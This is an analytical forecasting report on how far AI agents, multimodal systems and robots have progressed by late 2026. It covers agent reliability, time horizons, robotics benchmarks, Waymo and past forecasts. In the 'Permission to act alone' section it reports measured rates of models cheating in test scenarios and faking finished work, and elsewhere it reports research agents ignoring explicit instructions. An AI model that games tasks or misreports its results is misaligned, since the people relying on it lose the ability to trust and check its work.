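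Treatment involves more judgment than diagnosis. A doctor may have to persuade a frightened patient to accept surgery, or choose between a drug that works better and one the patient will actually take. If the patient then gets worse, the doctor has to consider whether the diagnosis was wrong. A simulation that ends with a diagnosis tests none of this. A trial comparing the health of patients treated with and without the system would be a better test, but a much slower one.

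Developers could also train models on hospital records, which show what happened to millions of patients after their doctors made a decision. That would give AI some of the feedback it lacks, without years of waiting. But the records show only the results of the treatment each patient received, so a model can't look up whether another treatment would have worked better.

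## How much can AI do at work without human help?

AI agents can finish many jobs that take a few hours on their own, but not reliably enough for people to stop checking the results. At Google DeepMind, AI writes more than three-quarters of the code, but people still have to edit about 88% of the changes. An agent that can solve a task in a test may fail at the same kind of task at work because it doesn't succeed every time or because the instructions are unclear. It also needs people's permission to work alone.

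### Reliability and task length

METR's best-known time horizons use a 50% success rate. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected in May 2026 that this is a low bar and that no data exist for 95% or 99%. A simple formula can fill the gap if one assumption holds. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, counting in minutes of human working time. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive substance:

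P = 2^(−t/T)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and T is the agent's 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. Doubling the task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

By this formula, the 80% horizon is 0.32 × T and the 99% horizon is about T/69. For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, these are 8.7 hours and 23 minutes. The formula treats a task as a chain of steps in which the agent never recovers from a mistake, so one failure ruins the whole task.

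Actual agents do worse on shorter tasks than the formula predicts. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, although METR cautioned that measurements at that length are noisy. From that figure, the formula gives an 80% horizon of 5.2 hours, but METR measured 3.1 hours.

Ord has since dropped the assumption. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who found that every agent's failure rate falls as a task continues. Hamilton's version adds an exponent, k:

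P = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

Setting k to 1 gives the original formula. For AI agents k is about 0.6, which changes the results a great deal:

| Agent with a 27-hour 50% horizon | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 99% horizon | 23 minutes | 84 seconds |
| Chance of finishing a 108-hour task | 6% | 20% |

For Mythos Preview, a k of 0.6 predicts an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours, so the measured 3.1 hours falls between the two versions' predictions. The 99% figures are much less certain. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord reports that it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, which would turn a horizon of 84 seconds into one of nearly half an hour. He concludes that nobody really knows how long a task agents can do with 99% reliability.

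Ord noted in an earlier paper that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate fall over time, even if agents don't become more careful as they go. Agents tend to fail the hard tasks early, so the tasks that remain are mostly easy ones. This fits METR's finding that, among tasks of similar length, GPT-5 always succeeded on some and always failed on others. An employer who could tell in advance which tasks an agent would succeed on could get dependable work from it despite a mediocre average success rate, but would otherwise have to check everything.

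People's success falls even more slowly as tasks get longer, with a k of about 0.37. The professionals METR hired succeeded on about half of the 90-minute tasks and more than a fifth of the 12-hour tasks. People may be better at recovering from mistakes, though Ord notes that pooling people of different ability could produce the same curve.

Hamilton found that k has hardly changed as AI models improved, so horizons at every success rate should lengthen at about the same pace. At METR's November growth rate, the 99% horizon would trail the 50% horizon by 22 months if failure rates were constant, and by about three years if k is 0.6. Neither lag would matter much to a forecast for 2035 if the curve holds for real work.

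### Inside the AI companies

Some of the most detailed figures on real work come from AI companies' own researchers. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, the rate at which its agents succeeded without help rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The table adds two kinds of work to the three described earlier, using figures from the Russian technology site ixbt.com's article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

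| Kind of work at OpenAI | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents' work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Handing over a job therefore saves much time only if the success rate is fairly high. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person starts from scratch if the attempt failed. At a 23% success rate, using the agent saves 6% of the person's time. At 46% it saves 29%, and at 79% it saves 62%.

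Agents can become very useful long before they can work unsupervised. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that in an internal poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

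AI agents at Google DeepMind can write code, but they finish few jobs on their own. They handled 11.9% of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) from start to finish in September 2026, up from 7.5% in April, according to ixbt.com's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). A person still checks every change before release. If the share kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it would reach 100% in early 2035. If it kept growing by the same proportion, it would reach 100% in 2028. Two measurements five months apart are too few to show which path is more realistic.

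Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end. That finding relies on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, so it is weaker evidence than the pull requests.

Infobae reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August. "Led" means Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran without supervision.

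### How OpenAI estimates success

OpenAI has to infer most of its results because researchers don't grade every job they delegate. In a September report, OpenAI said it used an AI agent to classify the outcomes, grouped the tasks by how long they would probably take a person, and left out those with uncertain outcomes. It updated the method for the November figures.

Leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes can greatly change the measured success rate. Suppose a fifth of all tasks had no clear outcome, and agents succeeded on 46% of the rest. The true success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%, but it would probably be below 46%, because AI tends to do better on work whose results are easy to check.

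The definition of help matters just as much. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Counting those as the agent's own successes would more than double its score on long tasks.

OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could explain part of the improvement. Suppose they delegated only two kinds of work, monitoring training runs and writing code for the systems that run models, and the success rates stayed at 79% and 25%, respectively. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

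Part of the rise in agents' success rate from 23% to 46% may reflect a change in the tasks they were given. The September report found that monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work agents do best, had grown noticeably since January. But researchers were also delegating more high-level work, which presumably lowers the success rate. OpenAI could separate these effects by giving its March and October agents the same set of old tasks. Until it does, the safest reading is that agents improved substantially, but perhaps by less than the doubled success rate suggests.

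### Are real horizons only minutes long?

Naam calculates in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is generous because Naam raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. The 41-fold and 33-fold gaps mentioned earlier come from these figures.

Agents could complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks but needed tasks as short as 16 minutes to reach 80%, because their success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. If they were equally likely to fail in every minute, doubling the length would square the success rate, and 46% would become 21%. OpenAI's figure for tasks twice as long is 35%. Many failures must therefore have causes other than length, such as a vague request or a kind of work that agents do badly, and these also cause failures on short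 tasks. Researchers may also hand over a long task only when it looks feasible, which would make the success rate fall even more slowly with length.

Some of Naam's gap comes from different ways of timing people. METR times people who know the field but are new to the task, whereas a researcher at OpenAI already knows the company's code and what previous experiments found. Naam cites an estimate that such an expert could be up to ten times as fast.

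At that upper limit, 16 minutes at OpenAI would correspond to 2.7 hours on METR's scale, close to the 3.1 hours METR measured for Mythos Preview. The 33-fold and 41-fold gaps would shrink to between three-fold and just over four-fold, or about two doublings. At METR's November pace, workplace performance would be six or seven months behind the benchmark. If experts are just three times as fast, the lag is more than a year. Timing could explain most of the gap, though Naam is right that it doesn't explain all of it.

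A human comparison would also help. Nobody would expect a new colleague to complete 80% of OpenAI's requests without asking a question, especially the ambiguous ones, so a low score on this measure doesn't by itself show that an agent is worse than a person.

Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. METR found a speedup at Anthropic, but that doesn't refute this claim, because the evidence METR could publish is mainly benchmark scores, which Naam distrusts.

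OpenAI's own figures for longer tasks are a better test, and they suggest faster growth. Its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so the length of task they could manage at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. In October, their success rate was 11 percentage points lower on the four-to-eight-hour tasks than on the two-to-four-hour ones. If it fell another 11 points when task length doubled again, the agents would complete 24% of eight-to-16-hour tasks, about the same as their March rate on tasks a quarter as long. That would be two doublings in seven months, almost exactly METR's pace.

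This calculation is crude. Changes in what researchers delegate could distort both it and Naam's trend, which covers only four months. Both trends could also be real, if agents are getting better at sustaining long tasks but still fail many short ones for reasons unrelated to length.

For 2035, the rate of growth matters more than the starting point. The worked specification earlier in the report requires an 80% success rate on jobs of up to 40 hours. Getting there from 16 minutes in October 2026 takes 7.2 doublings, so one every 15 months would be enough. Getting there from nine minutes takes about eight, or one every 14 months. So Naam's figures are a strong argument against expecting agents to finish week-long jobs dependably in 2027, but a weak one against expecting it by 2035. They would be a strong argument against 2035 too if vague requests and similar problems kept success below 80%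 however capable the agents became.

### Work without a clear finish

In many workplaces, nobody has fully defined the task. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that goals can change while people work, and that colleagues may disagree afterward about whether the result was good. Researchers led by a Princeton team tested agents on such work. They took the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them, and asked the papers' authors to review the results.

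*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, reports that human reviewers rejected both of the papers the agents wrote. Some of the agents' proposed directions impressed the reviewers, but the agents abandoned them on the basis of poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for calls to AI models unspent. The agents consulted AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the human reviewers, and responded by adding caveats. They also ignored explicit limits on paper length.

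Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach. Still, several of the faults, such as unspent money and ignored instructions, have little to do with taste. A person managing the project could have corrected them in minutes, which is why an agent can be close to useful on such work even though it is far from able to do it alone.

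The gap in judgment may be closing. OpenAI researchers who work on the first stage of training credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher said their main idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who work on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

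### Permission to act alone

An employer can plan around failures that an agent reports, but cheating is harder to manage because the job looks finished. An agent that succeeds at 95% of its tasks and reports that it failed the rest may need less supervision than one that succeeds at 99% and fakes the rest.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often this happens. Across 25 test scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. If the same rates applied at work, a firm that delegated 1,000 jobs would get about eight dishonest results from GPT-6.2 Astra and 41 from Claude Fable 5.2. Ordinary jobs may give agents more or fewer chances to cheat than the tests do. A firm can't learn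 the rate from an agent's own reports, so it has to keep checking a sample of the work.

In a Utah pilot, an AI from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit since October 5, 2026, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews each decision after it is made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

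The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. That is a tiny part of medicine, but the narrow scope makes sense because 500 patients are too few to rule out rare serious errors. If a physician finds no serious error among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If there are none among 500, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

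An error rate of 0.6% may be acceptable for acne creams, where most mistakes are mild and patients can stop the treatment, but it would be far too high for blood thinners or chemotherapy. To show with the same confidence that serious errors affect fewer than one patient in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 supervised cases without a serious error. Whether AI prescribes such drugs alone in 2035 will therefore depend partly on how soon someone starts collecting those cases, and on whether regulators accept results from an older model as evidence about its replacement.

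## How well can AI see, hear, simulate and act in the physical world?

An autonomous problem-solver that works with images, speech and simulations has to notice things, predict what will happen next and, for many jobs, move objects. By late 2026 AI could identify objects and plan simple physical tasks well, but it controlled robot arms much less reliably than people did when operating the same arms remotely. Driverless cars show that machines can work safely in public on their own, but that achieving this can take much longer than developers expect.

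### How one system combines these abilities

A language model represents each token of text as a vector, which is a list of numbers. To let it process pictures, developers add an encoder, a neural network that divides a picture into small patches and turns each patch into a vector that the model can process alongside the text. An audio encoder does the same with short slices of sound. Video requires many more vectors. If each frame takes 250, ten minutes of video at 30 frames a second takes 4.5 million. Sampling one frame a second reduces that to 150,000 but leaves out anything that happens between the samples.

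Older voice assistants use three programs in sequence. One transcribes the speech, a language model writes a reply, and a third reads it aloud. The transcript leaves out tone of voice and background noise, and each program adds a delay. Newer models take in sound and produce speech directly. People usually leave only about a fifth of a second between turns in a conversation, so a live system also has to predict when the speaker will stop.

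In engineering and science, a language model can use a simulator, an ordinary program that solves the equations for something like airflow or the stress in a beam. The model writes the input file, runs the program and reads the results, but it still has to choose the right equations and measurements.

A world model learns from recordings how a scene changes, including in response to actions. It can make predictions about a crumpled towel without anyone having measured the towel's exact shape, but its mistakes are harder to detect than a simulator's. *获得国际大赛冠军,破解“动作幻觉”难题,中国团队为机器人装上“智能大脑* (李, 2026) describes how a robot can use a world model to predict, before reaching for a cup, whether its hand will get there and whether a loose grip will let the cup slip.

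Developers increasingly control robots with a vision-language-action model, a single network that replaces separate modules for seeing, planning and acting. It converts camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026).

### Accepting several inputs and reasoning with them

A model that accepts images may still reason badly about them. In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott reported that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they received a text description of each puzzle instead of the picture. The logic was the same, so the models' main problem was seeing the puzzles accurately. In another test, an engineer enlarged the puzzles without changing their logic, and models' scores fell sharply.

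Some problems also require a system to combine its inputs. Testers can check for this by removing one. If a model answers 80% of questions about a video correctly with the sound on and 78% with it off, either the model hardly uses the sound or the questions don't require it. A good test uses questions that require both the picture and the sound.

For example, a technician trying to diagnose a noisy pump might film it with a phone while talking to the AI system.

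1. The technician says the noise started last week. The system asks for a closer view of the motor's nameplate and the bearing housing.
2. From the video, it reads that the shaft turns 1,500 times a minute, or 25 times a second, and it reads the bearing's part number. It can't measure the vibration by eye, because 30 frames a second is too slow to capture anything that vibrates more than 15 times a second.
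3. It runs a sound-analysis program on the recording, which finds clicks 90 times a second and a weaker vibration 50 times a second.
4. It looks up the part number and learns that the bearing has nine balls, each a fifth as wide as the circle their centers follow. Balls would pass a damaged spot on the outer ring 9/2 × 25 × (1 − 0.2) = 90 times a second, and one on the inner ring 9/2 × 25 × (1 + 0.2) = 135 times. The damage is therefore probably on the outer ring.
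5. It simulates the pump with a damaged bearing, and then with a damaged bearing and a misaligned shaft. Only the second simulation reproduces the vibration at 50 times a second, so a new bearing alone would soon wear out too.
6. It asks the technician to slow the motor to 1,200 turns a minute. If the diagnosis is right, the two rates should fall to 72 and 40, whereas a hum from other electrical equipment would stay at 50.
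7. Somebody stops the pump, takes off the cover, replaces the bearing and realigns the shaft.

The system would need both the sound, which gives the click rate, and the video, which gives the part number needed to interpret it. One misread digit could spoil the diagnosis. If the system read 1,800 instead of 1,500 on the nameplate, it would expect 108 clicks a second from the outer ring and find no match. A good system would then reread the nameplate.

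### Seeing, hearing and predicting

Dials are harder for AI models to read than nameplates. Stanford HAI reports that in early 2026 the best model on ClockBench read analog clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. A model that misreads clocks this often can't be trusted to read a pressure gauge, although newer models may do better.

Scores on spatial reasoning have risen fast. On part of the SPACE benchmark, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5, released 15 months later, scored 70.8%, according to Khoja and Hiscott. People average 88.9%. At the same pace, models would reach the human average by mid-2026, so a forecast for 2035 needs a harder test. One option is to give a system ordinary workplace video of gauges, drawings and machines, ask questions that depend on both picture and sound, and compare its answers with those of experienced technicians.

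The evidence on hearing is older and less precise. Khoja and Hiscott noted that GPT-5 was slower than people at some listening tasks, and that voice models from Sesame AI, a startup, were far better than those of the biggest AI companies. They took the startup's lead as a sign that the big companies had given sound a low priority. A useful test for 2035 would be to put the system on a live call with several people in a noisy room, then measure what share of decisions and figures it got right and how long it took to reply.

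World models are improving too, but their scores are hard to interpret. In June, the robotics company AGIBOT (2026) hosted a contest in Vienna with a track for world models. NeoVerse-ABot, from a team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, won the track with a score of 0.829, and 李 reports that it came first for image quality and for following the robot's actions. A model can do well on both and still be wrong about whether a grasp will hold. Truman Hickok's study of robot arms, *SO-101 Bench* (2026), cites evidence that publicly released world models often predict success for attempts that failed.

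Language models can also build world models out of explicit rules. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model worked out the mechanics of unfamiliar games, wrote them as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Games have exact rules, but nobody can write a short list of rules for how a wet plate behaves. A forecaster could test physical prediction by asking a model how likely each of 1,000 robot attempts is to succeed before the robot makes them, then scoring the answers against the results.

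### What robots could do in 2026

*2035，“All in AI”的猜想* (潘, 2026), an opinion article in a Chinese newspaper, wrongly links the Vienna contest's 526 teams to success rates of 89.4% in simulation and 12% in real settings. Both numbers appear in the AI Index, but they come from two other tests, both run in simulation. The best method on RLBench, a set of 18 short tasks such as stacking objects, averaged 89.4%. The best team in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge fully completed 12.4% of its household tasks. The AI Index adds to the confusion because its summary calls these "real household tasks", although they take place in simulated homes. The difference between the two numbers mostly reflects how much harder long household tasks are than short, well-defined tasks.

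*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten robot control models on 18 real tasks, including inserting a charger, hanging up mugs and packing a backpack. Each model attempted each task ten times. The best model, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of its 180 attempts. Expert human operators controlling the same kinds of robot remotely succeeded every time. The arms and cameras were therefore good enough for the tasks, and the failures came from the models.

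The models also performed much worse when their surroundings changed. Chen and colleagues tested 30 models on a larger set of 42 simulated tasks. The best model succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 76% for human experts. On tasks designed to test generalization, that model's score fell from 22 out of 100 to less than 2 when the background, lighting and clutter varied.

Those results are from July, and general-purpose AI has since done better. Hickok mentions a September comparison in which GPT-6 Astra, controlling the robot's hand through direct commands, ranked above all 40 public entries on RoboDojo. Hickok's own tests use an arm with parts that cost $120 to $150, and instructions such as "place the spool between the whistle and the tape". Nine specialized models each trained on the same simulated demonstrations, and the best got about 61% right in simulation. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol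 got 83% when it wrote code to plan and place objects but left the grasping to one of those specialized models, Galaxea 0.5.

On a smaller set of 60 simulated tasks, Hickok changed how GPT-6.1 Sol controlled the arm:

| Who controls the arm | Success |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, direct movement commands | 35% |
| Galaxea 0.5 alone | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, writing code | 67% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, writing code, with Galaxea 0.5 for grasping | 85% |

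The combination did best because the two models are good at different things. When a task required turning an object to fit a tight space, the combination succeeded 75% of the time, and no specialized model succeeded more than 17% of the time. This is some evidence that progress in language models carries over to physical work, at least to planning it. But on a real arm, the combination's median attempt took 197 seconds, compared with 38 for Galaxea 0.5 alone, and the time limit excluded the time the arm stood still while the language model ran.

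Benchmarks like these may be far too easy by 2035. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, provides a more durable measure by rating 14 practical tasks on how close robots are to doing them commercially.

| Stage in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | Assemble IKEA furniture, cook simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connect cables inside a computer, insert small objects precisely, water plants, clean a kitchen, take out the trash |
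| Validated in the lab | Sort packages, fold basic laundry, tidy a bedroom |
| Pilot use | Take a person through a large building, deliver food |
| Commercial use | Pick and place varied warehouse items, navigate underwater |

Robots that mainly move around are ahead of those that handle objects. Rivière and Denain explain that a robot can be 10 centimeters off course when it crosses a room, but not when it picks up a glass. Warehouse picking is an exception because a company can design the warehouse around the robot. Homes aren't designed around robots, so a household robot has to cope with new rooms and objects, and most demonstrations don't test whether it can.

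Robots can be useful even when they are slow. They usually take 3 to 10 times as long as people, but one that spends all afternoon folding laundry still helps if its owner is out.

### Why success in simulation overstates success in reality

Developers can run thousands of simulated attempts without breaking anything or paying someone to reset the table. To test how well the results carry over to a real robot, Hickok ran five systems, unchanged, in a simulation and on a real arm. Each system made 45 attempts in each setting, with the objects in matching positions. None had trained on real data from that arm.

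| System | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 24% | 16% |

Every system did worse in reality, by 9 to 31 percentage points, but the ranking stayed the same. The samples are small, so systems with close results could have ranked differently. The top two were only five successes apart on the real arm, which could easily be due to chance.

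Part of the gap arose because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm kept knocking it out of place. None of the best system's 16 real failures involved choosing the wrong object, although many tables had similar objects on them. In five of them, the arm knocked the bin, and in others it bumped something else or put the object down in the wrong place, such as on top of a neighboring object.

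*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robot hands, gives four more general reasons. Simulators often give the robot the exact position of everything, whereas a real robot has to work it out. Real motors don't respond exactly as simulated ones do. Most simulators simplify friction, soft materials and contact at several points at once. The resulting small errors put the robot in situations it never met in training, where it makes larger errors.

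Simulation can also mislead developers about which features matter. *SimRetract* (2026) trained a surgical robot entirely in simulation to take over a retractor, the tool that holds a wound open, from a surgeon's hand. The full system grasped the retractor in 94% of simulated trials and 90% of 50 real ones. When the developers removed a feature that marked out the instrument in the camera image, success fell only to 88% in simulation but to 22% in real trials.

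Simulation occasionally underestimates real performance. One system in *X2Real* (2026) put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real attempts but never in simulation. Across ordinary tasks, simulated and real success rates correlated at 0.96, but adding three precision tasks lowered the correlation to 0.74. Forecasts of what robots will do in 2035 should therefore rely on real trials. Simulated scores are still useful for comparing systems, provided someone has checked the ranking on real hardware for similar tasks.

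### Driverless cars: the safety record

Driverless cars are the best long-run case because companies have worked on them for well over a decade and now run them in ordinary traffic. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, is the largest operator in the United States. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the company's comparison of its cars with human drivers over 271 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury.

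Waymo produced these figures itself, but outside evidence supports them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, found that Waymos had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When the Waymo made a mistake, it was nearly always too cautious. One stopped in the right lane of a freeway it wasn't ready to use, and two other vehicles collided when one tried to get around it.

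Critics say the comparison with human drivers makes the software look better than it is. Waymo's cars are new and have expensive sensors, while the average human's car may be old and lack automatic emergency braking. That is a fair objection to the claim that AI drives better than an attentive person in an equally good car. But the average driver in the average car is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to replace today's traffic with Waymos.

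The record is still too short to compare deaths directly. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers at the national average rate would have had about three over this distance. The difference between three deaths and one could easily be due to chance. Most of the miles were also probably on slower roads, because public freeway rides began only in November 2025.

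### The freeway suspension

On November 5, 2026, three Waymos drove into an active construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company then stopped freeway rides everywhere it offered them, but kept testing with people behind the wheel outside California.

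Waymo already knew about the problem, and its cars were making the same kind of mistake almost six months after it paused freeway rides. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026) reported in May that the company had paused the rides to improve how its software handles construction zones and flooded roads. Kelety reports that the state cited similar incidents on May 18.

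The ban is consistent with the injury statistics, because a car can be safer than people on average and still handle one unusual situation badly. A regulator may reasonably object to a car that drives toward road workers before it hits one. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, says in WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that the cars identify everything on the road and make sophisticated judgments but often can't understand context. Most people who see police cars weaving slowly across every lane realize they should stay behind them, even if they have never seen this before.

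### How forecasts of driverless travel fared

In September 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people could experience driverless cars within five years. Waymo opened a service without safety drivers to the general public eight years later, and only in part of the Phoenix area. In 2016 Ford promised driverless cars in commercial ride services by 2021, but Argo AI, the company building its driving system, closed in 2022. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year, but neither happened on time. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in September 2026, according to Infobae.

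These are famous misses, not a random sample, and the people who made them had products to promote. But all the forecasters correctly predicted that a car could drive itself and were much too optimistic about how soon it could do so in enough places to matter. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has long followed such predictions, argues that getting a technology to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers. A Waymo once dropped him somewhere other than his house, even though he spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

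Driverless taxi services did eventually grow, which a forecast based on their slow progress from 2020 to 2023 would have missed. Waymo's paid trips in California rose from almost none a week in mid-2023 to about 284,000 a week by late 2025, according to Stanford HAI, and Baidu's Apollo Go gave about 11 million driverless rides in China in 2025. But Waymo may soon miss another target. In May 2026 it was giving 500,000 rides a week and aimed for a million by the end of the year, and in September the reported figure was still just over 500,000.

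The cars are also not fully independent. Stanford HAI notes that the services mostly run in areas with good weather, and that people elsewhere can take over when necessary. On the car industry's scale, Waymo's cars are at Level 4, which means they drive themselves within set limits. Nobody has built a Level 5 car, which could go anywhere a human driver could.

### Physical autonomy by 2035

By about 2012, Google's cars could drive on many ordinary roads with a person ready to intervene. If that corresponds roughly to "validated in the lab", cars took eight years from that stage to reach a first public driverless service and 14 years to reach half a million rides a week. On the same timetable, household robots that could fold laundry and tidy bedrooms in early 2026 would enter limited unsupervised service around 2034 and large-scale use around 2040.

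Robots could develop faster than self-driving cars did because most of their mistakes do less harm. A light, slow arm that drops a towel hurts nobody, so a company can sell it while it still fails often, and learn from those failures. Waymo couldn't do that with a two-ton car. Robots can also use language models, which cars didn't have in 2012. A language model already contains information about what a dishwasher is for, so the robot only has to be trained to load it.

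Progress in robotics would also be slower because housework involves dozens of skills, many of them with soft, wet or fragile things, while driving is a single skill. Training data is also scarce. Stanford HAI calls data the biggest constraint on robot models, because somebody has to collect it with a physical robot or an accurate simulation. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) similarly predicts that the pace of progress will depend on high-quality data. World models may help by generating artificial experience, but only if they correctly predict friction, weight and contact, which simulators now get wrong.

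Robots also have to be manufactured, whereas software can be copied, as Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* A manufacturer that made 10,000 robots in 2026 and doubled its output every year would make about five million in 2035. That would be a huge industry, but it would produce fewer than one new robot that year for every 400 households in the world. An AI that became an excellent plumber in 2034 would therefore do little of the world's plumbing in 2035.

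LEAP's AGI forecast doesn't cover any of this, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked only about non-physical work. But even in the slowest of LEAP's scenarios for the end of 2030, robots in some homes can load dishwashers and make coffee, though they are slower than most people and need a consistent environment and occasional human guidance. In that scenario, no car has reached Level 5 autonomy. In early 2026, the most complete dishwasher demonstration that Rivière and Denain found handled plates, bowls and glasses but no forks or knives, and the company hadn't shown the robot working in a new kitchen. Reaching even the slowest scenario would therefore take a moderate amount of progress in under five years.

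If AI is still short of general intelligence in 2035, there is perhaps a 60% chance that robots will be doing at least three of the six household tasks on Rivière and Denain's scale commercially, in homes they haven't seen before, and perhaps a 20% chance that they will be doing all six. These estimates are judgments, based mainly on laundry and tidying being close already and cooking being so far behind. Commercial use is much more likely in warehouses, on mapped roads and in factories, because people can keep those places predictable or limit where the machines go. By 2035 AI will probably diagnose the pump in the earlier example better than most technicians, but a person may well still do the repair, because old pumps have rusted bolts and awkward covers.

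## How accurate have earlier forecasts of AI capabilities been?

Since 2022 most forecasters have underestimated how well AI would do on tests, and very few foresaw its progress in mathematics. They have also underestimated how much people would pay for it. The best-known forecasts that predicted change too soon were mostly about AI replacing workers. Forecasters can adjust their predictions for 2035 to account for these errors, but the errors are weaker evidence than their number suggests because most come from one short burst of progress.

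### Test scores

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and other threats. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers. Both groups had given low probabilities to what AI went on to achieve:

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
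|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Better language models produced all four outcomes, so it makes more sense to treat the superforecasters' errors as one large mistake than as four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a one-in-32,000 chance of all four happening.

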